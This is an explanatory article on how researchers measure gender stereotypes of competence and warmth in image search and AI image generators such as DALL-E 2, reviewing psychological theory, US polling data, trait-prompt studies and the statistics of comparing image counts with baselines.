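# Gender stereotypes of competence and warmth in AI image generators

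## What are competence and warmth, and how do people assign them to men and women?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. When the prompt is "a portrait of an intelligent person", the person in the picture usually looks like a man or a woman, even though the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Over many pictures, one gender can appear more often than the other, in a pattern that matches an old stereotype that men are competent and women are warm. These are separate beliefs, and a generator may reproduce one without the other. So far researchers have better evidence for the link between competence and men than for the link between warmth and women.

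The adjective in such a prompt gives almost no visual instruction. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, call prompts like this under-specified because nobody can say what a sincere person looks like, yet a portrait of one needs an age, a skin colour and a face. They discuss two ways a system could handle the missing information. It could return ambiguous pictures, such as a person facing away from the viewer, or a varied set in which no single reading of the prompt dominates. They tested three generators from 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Because they asked for photographic portraits in colour, ambiguity was rare. At least one of their three annotators found no cue to gender in 6 percent of the images from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and this never happened with DALL-E 2. Annotators in such work record perceived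 gender, the gender a viewer reads from the picture, because the person shown does not exist and has no gender identity.

Developers train image generators on millions or billions of pictures from the web, each with some accompanying text. Training adjusts the program until its output fits the text, and the program can then make new pictures, even for sentences nobody has written before. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, so one picture of a man for "intelligent person" isn't evidence of a stereotype. Researchers have to run the prompt many times and count how often the pictures show men and women. Since the pictures and captions used in training come from people, it helps to know first what people believe about men and women.

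### The two dimensions and their parts

Competence and warmth became standard terms through the stereotype content model. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) sets out the theory, which starts from the idea that people meeting a stranger or an unfamiliar group need to know what the others intend and whether they can carry it out. Warmth is perceived friendliness and good intent towards others, and competence is perceived ability to carry out one's aims. Many stereotypes are mixed under this theory, whereas psychologists had often treated prejudice as plain dislike. For example, Americans tend to see elderly people as warm but incompetent and to pity them, and to see rich people as competent but cold and to envy them.

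The theory also predicts that people will see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. In one study by Fiske and colleagues, 148 students at the University of Massachusetts each rated about half of 25 groups. Across groups, perceived status correlated with perceived competence at 0.98, and perceived competition correlated with warmth at −0.64. A correlation as high as 0.98 could mean that the status and competence scales measured the same thing. To guard against this, the researchers had removed education from the status scale, since "well educated" and "intelligent" overlap, but the correlation was still as high as in their previous study.

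The same students rated men and women. Men fell in a cluster with professionals and rich people that averaged 4.29 for competence and 3.23 for warmth on a five-point scale. Women fell in a cluster that averaged 3.78 for competence and 3.79 for warmth. This only partly fits the stereotype, because the women's cluster was rated less competent than the men's but well above the lowest. These results call for some caution because 111 of the 148 raters were women, and people tend to rate their own groups well on both dimensions. The category "women" also covers very different images. In an earlier study from the same paper, participants rated housewives much higher on warmth than on competence, and did the reverse for businesswomen and feminists.

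A second, broader pair of terms goes back to the psychologist David Bakan in 1966. Agency covers the qualities that help a person reach goals, and communion those that help a person form and keep relationships. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) divides agency into competence and assertiveness, and communion into warmth and morality. Competence is the ability to do something well, and assertiveness is the drive to do it, so "capable" belongs to competence and "ambitious" to assertiveness. Within communion, "friendly" belongs to warmth and "fair" to morality. The researchers tested the scheme on 1,808 people in Germany, France, Australia, Poland, China and the United States, and both the two-part and the four-part version fitted the answers in every country. Participants described themselves, so the results show how traits group together but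 not which sex people associate them with.

The finer division matters because researchers often use "competence" and "agency" as synonyms. The competence scale in the 2002 work includes "confident", which belongs under assertiveness in the four-part scheme. On that scale, someone who believes that men are more assertive than women but equally competent will seem to rate men as more competent.

In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) objected that earlier researchers had fixed the two dimensions in advance, and that people left to themselves might use others. In seven studies with 4,451 participants, they estimated the dimensions from how people organised social groups. The first was agency, which here includes socioeconomic success, and the second was beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion was not a separate dimension but emerged from a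 group's position on the other two. The original ABC model (agency, beliefs, communion) therefore has two dimensions, though researchers who apply it often treat it as having three.

Fraser and colleagues took 16 pairs of opposite adjectives from the agency-beliefs-communion model: six for agency, four for beliefs and six for communion. The positive words for agency are powerful, high-status, dominating, wealthy, confident and competitive. None of these means intelligent or capable, so if a generator draws men for all six, that is evidence that it associates men with power and money, but very little evidence that it associates them with competence. The communion words mix friendliness with morality, since they include "friendly" as well as "trustworthy" and "altruistic". *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, separates these qualities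 by listing six commonly used dimensions: morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs.

### From the checklist to the prompt

The usual way to measure a stereotype is much older than these theories. In 1933 Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave Princeton students a list of character traits and had them mark the ones that best described various ethnic and racial groups. If most students marked the same few traits for a group, Katz and Braly took that agreement as a shared stereotype. They found the agreement too strong to come from the students' own dealings with those groups, and attributed it largely to public attitudes. Other psychologists repeated the exercise at Princeton roughly every twenty years and tracked how the stereotypes changed.

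Participants given a checklist can only tick the words on it. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, report that one group of researchers added 300 attributes to the original list, which made the task much harder for participants. A list based on two underlying dimensions only has to sample both reasonably well. Andrea Abele and colleagues drew up such a list in 2008, working in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States. They chose adjectives that were about equally flattering and equally common in each language, so that a difference between countries would not simply reflect a rare or rude translation.

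Otterbacher and colleagues took 68 adjectives from that work and reversed the checklist method, which named a group and collected traits. They put each adjective into an image search query, such as "intelligent person", and looked at the gender of the people in the results. Fraser and colleagues did the same with image generators, using trait prompts worded "portrait of a … person". A trait prompt is a prompt that names a personality trait and no gender. Fraser's team changed some of the adjectives, for example replacing "cold" with "unfriendly" because the generators had drawn people who were freezing.

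That small repair shows that adjectives suited to a questionnaire may not work as prompts. Survey respondents know that "warm" refers to character, but an image generator asked for a "warm person" may show someone in a thick jumper. Warmth words seem to carry more of this risk than words like "intelligent".

### What people believe

The best long record of explicit beliefs comes from American opinion polls. In *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020) combined 16 nationally representative polls with 30,093 adult respondents. The first poll was from 1946, and the last, which the researchers commissioned themselves, was from April 2018. In each poll, respondents answered the same basic question about whether a given trait is more true of women, more true of men, or equally true of both. Three of the researchers independently sorted the traits into communion (13 traits,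 such as affectionate, compassionate and emotional), agency (17, such as ambitious, aggressive and decisive) and competence (10, such as intelligent, creative and organized).

Their main measure is the percentage of people who chose women, excluding those who answered "equal." If 300 of 1,000 people say women and 500 say men, the figure is 300 out of 800, or 37.5 percent. A figure of 50 percent means that equal numbers chose women and men.

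| | Average over the polls, share choosing women | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 85% | from 54% in 1946 to 97% in 2018 |
| Agency | 32% | no significant trend |
| Competence | 64% | rising |
| "Intelligent" or "smart" alone | 66% | from 34% in 1946 to 65% in 2018 |

Among people who see any difference in warmth between the sexes, the belief that women are warmer has become almost unanimous. Americans no longer see men as the more competent sex, and those who do see a difference in competence mostly rate women higher. Men keep an advantage only in agency, which covers traits of drive and dominance.

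These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out people who see no difference between the sexes, and for competence those people are now the majority. The share of respondents who called the sexes equally competent rose from a quarter in 1946 to 70 percent in 2018. The World Economic Forum's *The more competent sex* (2019) reports that in 2018, 86 percent said the sexes were equally intelligent, 9 percent said women were more intelligent and 5 percent said men were. The article's subtitle, "Why America thinks women are smarter than men", overstates this result.

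Some of the trends are also better supported than others. The rise in competence held up in all four of Eagly and colleagues' checks, including one for the switch from doorstep interviews to telephone and then to online panels. The rise in communion became statistically uncertain when they allowed for that switch. The rise in "intelligent" depends on the 1946 poll, since no one asked about it again until 1989, and from then on respondents steadily favoured women. The trends remained after controlling for the number of "equal" answers or for how flattering each trait was, both of which political correctness might make relevant by pushing people towards answering "equal" or complimenting women. In fact, respondents attributed the less likeable communal traits to women more readily than the likeable ones.

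Eagly and colleagues explain the pattern through social role theory, which holds that people infer a group's character from the work they see its members do. As women gained education and jobs, people came to see them as more competent. But many of the new jobs were in teaching, health care and services, which strengthened the impression that women are communal. The jobs did little to make women seem more agentic, because men still held more of the positions of authority. Eagly and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that a lower-status group must seem less competent, which they attribute to the stereotype content model among others.

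The polls and the 2002 study disagree partly because they used different questions. Poll respondents gave their own opinion and compared the sexes directly. Participants in the 2002 study judged how American society views each group, and were told that their personal beliefs were of no interest. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used the second kind of question with 97 English speakers recruited online, most of them under 36. Among seven groups defined by gender or sexuality, women got the highest rating for warmth and men the highest for competence. The sample was small, and the competence scale again included words that would count as agency in the polls. Still, both results can be true, because a person may think women and men are equally intelligent and also think that society credits men with more competence.

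Polls and ratings both depend on what people are willing to say. None of the 16 polls included an implicit measure, which infers an association from behaviour such as how quickly someone sorts words, and Eagly and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. Impressions of faces provide indirect evidence. In *Revealing Hidden Gender Biases in Competence Impressions of Faces*, DongWon Oh, Elinor Buck and Alexander Todorov (2019) used artificial faces that they could alter by degrees to look more or less competent. The competent-looking faces also looked more attractive, so the researchers built a second version that removed attractiveness. Viewers saw the faces made competent in this way as more confident and more masculine, and more often took them for men. Of all the human evidence, this is the closest to prompting an image generator with a trait, because the study started from a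 trait and gender appeared in the resulting face. Its link between competence and masculinity runs opposite to the polls' findings.

Competence and warmth hold up well as dimensions across languages, and researchers have reproduced the stereotype content model in several cultures. There is less evidence from outside the United States about which of these traits people assign to men and which to women. The 73-year record of those beliefs is American, but generators learn from pictures and captions from many places. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people from different regions knew different stereotypes about the same groups. American opinion is therefore a reasonable guide for English prompts, but it is doubtful that it applies more widely.

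### What women are like and what they should be like

All the findings so far concern descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what men and women are like. Prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about what they should be like. Otterbacher and colleagues cite research in which descriptive stereotypes changed as women took on leadership roles, while prescriptive stereotypes stayed much the same. The usual sign of a prescriptive stereotype is backlash, a penalty for breaking it. For example, interviewers may see a woman who promotes herself as competent but unlikeable, and reject her for it. Men who seem too modest can also be penalized.

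If most generated portraits of "a caring person" show women, the source might be photographs of women caring for people, or staged photographs in which someone cast a woman because she looked right for the part. Pictures are not labeled as one or the other. Polls about what women are like would be a poor comparison for the staged photographs.

Although the belief that women are warm is nearly unanimous, *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) argues that people also hold an "uncommunal" stereotype of women as more conniving, deceitful and vindictive than men. To explain how one person can believe both, the paper proposes that observers expect women to be kind in public but ruthless in private. It presents this as a theory with propositions to test and draws support from earlier studies, including analyses of large bodies of text in which words such as "vindictive" and "gossip" are more closely associated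 with women than with men. The paper notes that the stereotype is hard to disprove because it concerns hidden conduct. The theory's first proposition is also limited to women in leadership.

If the idea is right, an experimenter who tests only "friendly" and "caring" could find a link to women and conclude that the generator treats women as more good-natured than men, even though "manipulative" would have produced women too. Fraser's pairs of opposites partly guard against this because they include words such as "dishonest" and "untrustworthy". The paper also cites research in which women smiled more than men only when they knew someone was observing them. People posing for a photograph know they are being observed, so a collection of photographs would tend to preserve the public side of the stereotype.

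### Counting pictures, and what to compare the count with

A set of pictures can have two kinds of gender bias. Representational bias is a skew in how often women or men appear. Presentational bias is a difference in how they appear, such as who smiles, who looks straight at the viewer, or who wears a suit. For example, a generator could draw as many women as men for "an intelligent person" but show all the men, and none of the women, at lecterns. The trait studies mostly measure representational bias, which the rest of this discussion covers.

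The simplest test for a link between a trait and a gender compares images from two prompts, one that includes the trait and a baseline that uses the same words without it, such as "a portrait of a person". The association is the difference between the share of women under the trait prompt and the share under the baseline. The baseline is necessary because generators produce uneven shares of women and men even when the prompt mentions no trait. When Fraser and colleagues made 24 baseline portraits with each system, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to draw women and DALL-E 2 tended to draw men.

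Some arithmetic shows why the baseline is the right thing to divide by. Surveys ask how well a trait fits each sex, while a prompt fixes the trait and leaves the sex to vary. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of a woman, given the trait = (share of women who have the trait ÷ share of men who have it) × odds of a woman overall

Suppose that 30 percent of baseline portraits show women, and that the portraits represent a population of imaginary people in which "affectionate" fits twice as large a share of the women as of the men. The odds that "an affectionate person" is a woman are then 2 × 30/70, which is equivalent to 46 percent women. Men are still the majority, but the trait is clearly associated with women. Dividing the odds under the trait prompt by the odds under the baseline gives the odds ratio, which is 2 here. An odds ratio of 1 means that the trait makes no difference. Generators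 don't contain such a population, but the analogy helps to interpret the odds ratio.

Odds ratios also capture differences near the extremes better than percentage points do. A generator that draws 95 percent men for "a person" can add at most five points for "an intelligent person". A rise from 95 to 99 percent is four points, the same as a rise from 50 to 54, but the first multiplies the odds of a man by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2. But odds ratios are unstable when there are few pictures. With 12 per adjective, as in Fraser's test, one picture more or less moves the share by 8 points, and at the extremes it can change the odds ratio enormously. Fraser's group dealt with this by pooling adjectives.

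Deciding whether an association is a bias requires a standard to compare the pictures with. Studies of occupations can use employment statistics. If a third of doctors in a country are women but only a tenth of the pictures for "doctor" show women, the pictures exaggerate men's majority. No such statistics exist for intelligent or friendly people. Three other standards remain, and they can give different results for the same set of pictures.

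Parity, an even split between women and men, is the simplest baseline. It needs no data and suits anyone who cares about what users will see. But it doesn't separate the effect of the trait from the generator's overall gender skew, so "affectionate" would count as leaning male in the example above.

Comparing results with a baseline isolates the effect of the trait, which a claim about stereotypes requires, but it misses a generator's overall bias. A generator that draws men nine times out of ten for every prompt would show no association between gender and any trait, even though its pictures heavily overrepresent men. The choice of baseline also matters, because the prompt "person" may itself produce mostly men in one system and mostly women in another.

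Human belief, the third yardstick, shows whether a generator repeats, softens or exaggerates a stereotype. One crude way to turn a poll into an expected share of pictures is to assume that people who answered "equal" would draw women half the time and everyone else would draw only the sex they chose. The 2018 answers on intelligence then give about 52 percent women, and the averages over all the polls give about 77 percent for communion and 38 percent for agency. By this standard, a generator that drew mostly men for "intelligent" would be out of line with what Americans say they believe, whereas one that drew mostly women for "affectionate" would be roughly in line with it. These figures are only a rough guide because the polls do not measure how large people think the differences are. If people were asked instead how society sees the sexes, the expected share of women for "intelligent"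 would probably fall below half.

Davani and colleagues add a warning that applies to all three: an over-represented association is not automatically a stereotype. Pictures of seventeenth-century French kings as white men, for example, are accurate. Davani and colleagues say that calling a pattern a stereotype requires specifying the group, the attribute, how the two are linked, who holds the belief and in what setting. For "intelligent person", the attribute is clear, and the group is whichever gender the pictures favour. It is much less clear who holds the belief, since most Americans deny holding it.

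## Which traits did image search and DALL-E 2 show as male or female?

Two studies tested nearly the same list of adjectives on different kinds of system. Otterbacher and colleagues used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which finds existing pictures. Six years later, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, by the Microsoft researchers Naik and Nushi (2023), used DALL-E 2, which generates new ones. Both studies are now dated, because search results change constantly and OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* listed 12 May 2026 as DALL-E 2's shutdown date. The shared list still allows a trait-by-trait comparison between a generator and the pictures people were already finding on the web.

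The adjectives come from the 2008 questionnaire work mentioned earlier, in which 548 people rated 69 trait words for agency and communion (Abele, 2008). Words rated high for agency tended to be rated low for communion, which makes some of the adjectives hard to use as tests of one stereotype alone. "Egoistic", for example, suggests both drive and a lack of concern for others, so pictures of men would fit the belief that men are agentic and the belief that men are cold equally well.

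### Traits in Bing image search

Otterbacher and colleagues ran their 68 trait queries in Bing's markets for the United Kingdom, the United States, India and South Africa. They asked for 1,000 images each time and usually got slightly fewer. They also ran "person" alone as a baseline. They kept only photographs, about 300 per trait query, because human judges could not tell the gender in more than half of the drawings returned for "person", many of which were as simple as stick figures.

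The researchers mostly used Clarifai, a commercial program that labels the contents of pictures, to classify the photographs by gender. It returned its 20 likeliest labels for each photograph. If these included words such as "girl" or "mom" and no male words, the researchers counted the photograph as showing women, and they did the reverse for men. The remaining photographs were counted as "other", which included mixed groups, people of unclear gender, and photographs whose labels did not mention gender. The researchers checked this method against human judges on the "person" images. It was right for 89 percent of the photographs it classified as showing women and 95 percent of those it classified as showing men. It found 60 percent of the photographs of women and 67 percent of those of men, so it undercounted women slightly more than men.

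For "person", 42 percent of the photographs showed men and 18 percent showed women. Excluding those classed as "other", 70 percent showed men. The gap was wider among the top results, the ones users look at.

The researchers then sorted the traits with k-means clustering. Each query becomes a point defined by its shares of women, men and "other". The program places three centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Forty-two traits fell into the same cluster in all four markets. The first three columns of figures below are averages for those traits, and the last two are calculated from them.

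| | Women | Men | Other | Women, leaving out "other" | Odds ratio for women, against "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 18% | 42% | 40% | 30% | 1 |
| Masculine cluster (17 traits) | 19% | 38% | 43% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Gender-neutral cluster (13 traits) | 19% | 23% | 58% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Feminine cluster (12 traits) | 37% | 23% | 39% | 62% | 3.8 |

The masculine cluster contains "competent", "intelligent", "rational", "ambitious", "boastful", "conceited", "conscientious", "consistent", "decisive", "determined", "gullible", "independent", "industrious", "lazy", "persistent", "self-critical" and "vigorous". Men outnumbered women two to one in Bing's results for these traits, which Otterbacher and colleagues interpret as the stereotype of the competent man. But the ratio of men to women was slightly higher for "person", so adding one of these adjectives did not, on average, make men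 more common. Individual traits, including "intelligent", could still have differed from the cluster's average.

Later evidence on "intelligent" comes from *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022). In March 2021 the researchers searched for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex, and counted only pictures with a single face. On Google, women made up about half of the pictures for "person" and about 30 percent for "intelligent person". Adding "intelligent" also shifted the results towards men on Baidu and Bing, though much less on Bing than on Google or Baidu. On Yandex, which had the most heavily male results for "person", it shifted them towards women. The researchers used several browsers and locations and counted a picture again each time it appeared in a new one, so their significance tests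 make the findings look firmer than they are. Still, the drop on Google is large, and it is better evidence than the 2017 clusters that image search associates "intelligent" with men.

The feminine cluster did depart from the baseline. It contains "warm", "sensitive", "emotional", "expressive", "fair", "open-minded" and "outgoing". The other five traits are "detached", "insecure", "perfectionistic", "self-confident" and "shy". Calling the whole cluster warm is strange, because "detached" is close to the opposite of "warm" and "self-confident" is a standard agentic trait.

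Most of the plain warmth words ("caring", "affectionate", "supportive", "friendly", "helpful" and "understanding") fell in the gender-neutral cluster. The other traits in that cluster were "able", "active", "communicative", "competitive", "self-sacrificing", "sociable" and "vulnerable". Otterbacher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the search results reinforce a view of women as "warm and other-oriented". Their clusters support "warm" better than "other-oriented", since most of the traits that concern other people are in the neutral cluster.

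Whether the "gender-neutral" cluster was neutral also depends on what it is compared with. It had an unusually large "other" category, probably because photographs of someone caring or supportive often include a second person, who may be of the other sex. Among the remaining photographs, 45 percent showed women, which is slightly less than half but well above the 30 percent for "person". Bing therefore showed no link between caring and women if parity is the standard, but compared with its own baseline, the whole cluster leaned mildly towards women, including "able" and "competitive" as well as "caring".

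Otterbacher and colleagues suggest that status explains the split among the communal words. They draw on research that separates low-status warm traits, such as "insecure" and "shy", from traits such as "friendly" and "supportive", which don't harm a person's standing. By this explanation, Bing matched women mainly with the traits that hold people back. That fits "insecure" and "shy" but not "self-confident", "outgoing" and "open-minded", so it explains only part of the cluster.

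The remaining 26 traits changed cluster between markets. (The paper's text gives 27 changing traits and 41 consistent ones, but its tables list 26 and 42.) "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" were feminine in the United States and India and masculine in the United Kingdom and South Africa. "Capable" was masculine in the United States and India and neutral in the other two. "Dogmatic" and "obstinate" were neutral in India and masculine elsewhere.

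These differences are weak evidence of differences in national culture. K-means assigns every trait to a cluster, so a handful of photographs can move a trait near a border from one cluster to another. The four markets also weren't independent tests. For a typical trait, the British and South African results shared nearly 80 percent of their images, which would be enough to explain why the results for those two markets so often match.

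### Did Bing penalize competent women?

In the same study, Otterbacher and colleagues used the British results to look at presentational bias. They checked whether Clarifai's labels for each photograph included any word from a standard list about power, such as "success" or "superior", and then compared men and women under the trait queries with men and women under "person". They concluded that Bing's pictures contain a backlash effect, in which agentic men gain power and agentic women lose it.

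| Query | Men with power labels | Women with power labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 64% | 35% |
| "Intelligent" | 73% | 36% |
| "Persistent" | 60% | 35% |
| "Competent" | 71% | 26% |
| "Conscientious" | 70% | 21% |
| Average of 12 agentic traits | 71% | 28% |
| "Warm" | 45% | 20% |
| Average of 7 traits from the feminine cluster | 58% | 24% |

Men gained power labels for ten of the twelve agentic traits. Otterbacher and colleagues report that the gains for "determined" and "independent" were statistically significant. Women had no comparable gain for any of the twelve.

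The evidence for a penalty is weaker. Women in the results for "intelligent" and "persistent" had power labels as often as women in the results for "person". For the other ten traits, they had them less often. But a typical query returned only about 60 photographs of women, so the shortfall of nine percentage points for "competent" amounts to five or six photographs.

The bottom row of the table is stronger evidence against the backlash reading, because women who conformed to the stereotype lost more power labels than women who broke it. The share of women given power labels fell to 24 percent for traits in the feminine cluster, such as warm and sensitive, and to 28 percent for agentic traits, such as competent. A penalty for breaking the stereotype should not have affected the women who conformed to it. The study's significance test supports a difference between the change for men and the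 change for women, but that difference could come entirely from a bonus that only men receive.

Another problem is that Clarifai supplied both the gender and the power labels. *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) tested Clarifai and five other taggers on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and holds the same neutral pose. Clarifai gave men more labels for character traits than it gave women. It applied "intelligence" to 55 portraits, 53 of them of men. It also identified only 41 percent of the women as women, but nearly all of the men as men.

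These portraits had no lecterns or suits that could explain the difference. Clarifai's own bias may therefore partly explain why it gave Bing's photographs of men more labels related to power. It may also partly explain another result of the 2017 study, in which 35 percent of women in the results for "person" had labels from a list of sexual words, compared with 2 percent of men. Kyriakou and colleagues found that Clarifai used "sexy" and "pretty" only for women, even when everyone wore the same T-shirt. A constant bias would affect the baseline and the trait queries alike, so comparing them would cancel out much of it. The comparison would not cancel out a tendency to give men more power-related labels the more intelligent or determined they look.

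### Fourteen traits with no women

Naik and Nushi used 63 of the 68 adjectives, leaving out "chaotic", "consistent", "loyal", "shy" and "vulnerable". They asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of" a person with each trait and kept the first 50 images that contained people. Three paid online workers judged each image, and the researchers dropped any image on which all three disagreed. The study also covered Stable Diffusion, but the trait results are only for DALL-E 2 because more than half of Stable Diffusion's images for some traits showed no people.

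Leaving out Stable Diffusion matters because its default gender was the opposite of DALL-E 2's. For "person", DALL-E 2 produced 70 percent men, while Stable Diffusion produced 66 percent women and 28 percent men. A trait that didn't change these defaults would look masculine in DALL-E 2 and feminine in Stable Diffusion.

For fourteen traits, every DALL-E 2 image showed a man. Of these, "intelligent" and "rational" most clearly describe competence. "Decisive", "energetic", "industrious", "striving" and "strong-minded" relate more to drive and assertiveness, and "boastful", "dogmatic" and "egoistic" describe unpleasant forms of those qualities. The other four are "gullible", "moral", "reliable" and "self-critical".

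For five traits, women were at least as common as men: "affectionate", "harmonious", "sensitive", "supportive" and "warm".

Naik and Nushi conclude that DALL-E 2 associated competence with men and warmth with women. However, a trait had to reach 100 percent men to be on the men's list and only 50 percent women to be on the women's list. With a 50 percent threshold, the men's list would be far longer. If the five traits on the women's list are the only ones for which women reached 50 percent, men were in the majority for the other 58, including "caring", "friendly", "helpful", "understanding" and "emotional".

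DALL-E 2 tended to draw people who looked over 60 for caring and altruistic behaviour, and people who looked between 40 and 60 for rationality. This may reflect the stereotype of elderly people as warm, which is about age rather than gender and would not show up in a count of women and men.

The male list also fits competence poorly. It includes "gullible", which is nearly the opposite of intelligent. "Moral" and "reliable" belong to the morality side of communion, and self-criticism is hardly part of the stereotype of the commanding man. "Competent", "capable" and "able" were among the 63 adjectives, but none of them is on the list. Each may have missed it by a single picture of a woman, since the list required 100 percent men and so excluded an adjective with 49 men out of 50 just as it did one with 26.

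The six adjectives most plainly about competence are "able", "capable", "competent", "creative", "intelligent" and "rational". DALL-E 2 drew only men for two of them, "intelligent" and "rational" (33 percent), and for 12 of the other 57 adjectives (21 percent). This is a rough comparison, and with only six words the difference means very little. The results for "intelligent" and "rational" are striking, but they don't show that competence was what the fourteen all-male adjectives had in common.

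### How surprising are fifty men out of fifty?

Suppose that an adjective has no effect on gender, so that each new picture has the same 70 percent chance of showing a man as a picture of "a person". The chance that all 50 do is

0.7 × 0.7 × … × 0.7 (fifty times) = 0.7⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00000002

or about 2 in 100 million. The default can't account for even one such trait, let alone fourteen.

Under the same assumption, each picture has a 30 percent chance of showing a woman, so 50 pictures should contain about 15 women. The chance of 25 or more is also low, at about 1 in 500, but it is about 100,000 times higher than the chance of getting 50 pictures of men. An even split gives an odds ratio of 2.3 in favour of women. The odds ratio for the all-male traits has no finite value because the odds of a woman were zero.

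Both calculations treat the 70 percent as exact, when it comes from just 50 pictures of "a person". With so few, the true share of men could reasonably lie anywhere between about 56 and 81 percent. Taking whichever end of the range is less favourable to each finding gives this:

| | If "person" gives 70% men | At the unfavourable end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 50 men out of 50 | 2 in 100 million | 3 in 100,000 (at 81% men) |
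| Chance of 25 or more women out of 50 | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 4 (at 56% men) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the all-male traits, even though the researchers tested 63 traits. Even if each image had an 81 percent chance of showing a man, the probability that one or more of the 63 traits would come out all male is about 0.2 percent.

Whether the five traits on the women's side could be due to chance depends heavily on the baseline share of men. If it is 70 percent, chance would produce an average of only 0.15 traits with 25 or more women, so five is far too many to be an accident. If it is 56 percent, chance would produce about 15, so five is fewer than expected. A few hundred pictures of "a person" would have cost very little to make and would have shown which percentage is closer to the truth.

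The five adjectives are all communal. By a rough count, 25 of the 63 adjectives describe communion, so five drawn at random would all be communal about once in a hundred draws. Warmth words therefore probably raised the share of women in DALL-E 2's pictures, but it is uncertain by how much, and the pictures for "caring" and "friendly" still showed fewer women than men.

The calculation rules out the default as an explanation for the all-male traits, but at least two others remain. A stereotype about each trait could be responsible. Or DALL-E 2 may have drawn a narrower range of pictures once the prompt included an adjective, settling on one type of face for each. If most of those faces were male, many adjectives would produce only men, whatever they meant. This would explain "gullible" and "self-critical", which a stereotype of competence does not. It would less easily explain why the adjectives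 that did not produce only men were ones like "warm" and "affectionate". Fraser and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 with other adjectives and got a conflicting result, which is another reason not to treat the fourteen all-male results as an established fact about the system.

### Where the two lists agree

Half of the all-male traits were already in the Bing study's consistently masculine cluster. The table sorts the nineteen traits that Naik and Nushi singled out by where they fell in that study.

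| In Bing, 2017 | DALL-E 2: men only | DALL-E 2: women at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine in all four markets | boastful, decisive, gullible, industrious, intelligent, rational, self-critical | none |
| Varied by market | dogmatic, egoistic, energetic, moral, reliable, striving, strong-minded | harmonious |
| Gender-neutral in all four markets | none | affectionate, supportive |
| Feminine in all four markets | none | sensitive, warm |

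No trait that was consistently masculine or feminine in Bing had the opposite gender in DALL-E 2. Sixteen of Bing's seventeen masculine traits were among the 63 adjectives on DALL-E 2's list, so fourteen adjectives picked at random from that list would include three or four of them on average. They would include seven or more about 2 percent of the time, so the overlap is probably real, though far from complete. "Competent", "ambitious", "determined" and "independent" were masculine in every Bing market but are missing from DALL-E 2's all-male list.

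"Gullible" is the most informative of the seven traits. It was masculine in both systems, six years apart and under different measures, so its place on DALL-E 2's list is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of fifty pictures. An association between men and competence on the web would not explain why a word for being easily fooled was also masculine. A simpler explanation for Bing is that it showed men by default and "gullible" did not change that.

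Bing and DALL-E 2 agreed less on feminine traits than on masculine ones. Eleven of Bing's twelve feminine traits were on DALL-E 2's list, but DALL-E 2 showed as many women as men for only two of them, "warm" and "sensitive". For "emotional", "expressive" and "insecure", Bing showed more women than men in all four markets, while DALL-E 2 showed mostly men. The two differed most on "reliable", which was feminine in three of Bing's markets and neutral in the fourth, but for which DALL-E 2 showed no women.

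For "person", Bing and DALL-E 2 both gave 70 percent men, once Bing's "other" photographs are set aside. DALL-E 2 was much more skewed on masculine traits. Bing's masculine cluster averaged 67 percent men, again excluding "other", while DALL-E 2's pictures for seven of those traits had no women in them. Naik and Nushi similarly found both generators more skewed than image search for occupations. They also tried prompts that named a gender, but only for occupations.

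The agreement between the lists doesn't prove that DALL-E 2 learned its associations from pictures like Bing's. OpenAI did not publish the training data, and Otterbacher and colleagues could not tell whether the skew in Bing came from its ranking program or from the photographs and text on the web. A search engine can return a man for "rational person" because someone wrote those words next to his photograph, but a generator makes a new image and must have learned a pattern across many photographs.

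## How do researchers rate the gender shown in an image?

A result such as fifty men out of fifty depends on someone judging the gender shown in each image, and the trait studies collect those judgments in different ways. Fraser and her colleagues rated every picture themselves, while Naik and Nushi hired online workers. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) prompted DALL-E 3 and newer versions of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion with "competent person" and "warm person", and relied mostly on a single coder to rate the images.

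| | Fraser and colleagues | Naik and Nushi | Weinmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures per trait word, per generator | 12 | 50 | 64 |
| Baseline pictures per generator | 24 | 50 | 64 |
| Raters | the three authors | three paid workers per picture | one author, with a second author on 20% |
| Gender categories | female, male, gender neutral, no gender information | female, male | woman, man |
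| Final label | average of the three | answer given by at least two | first coder's answer |

### From the prompt to a usable picture

Some researchers adjust their prompts to get faces that are easier to rate. Naik and Nushi tried four wordings and kept the one that gave the clearest faces in each generator, "a portrait of" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion. Fraser and colleagues added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film, to their prompts for Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which otherwise tended to produce artistic or black-and-white pictures. These changes work, but the generators then receive different prompts, so part of any difference between their images could come from the wording.

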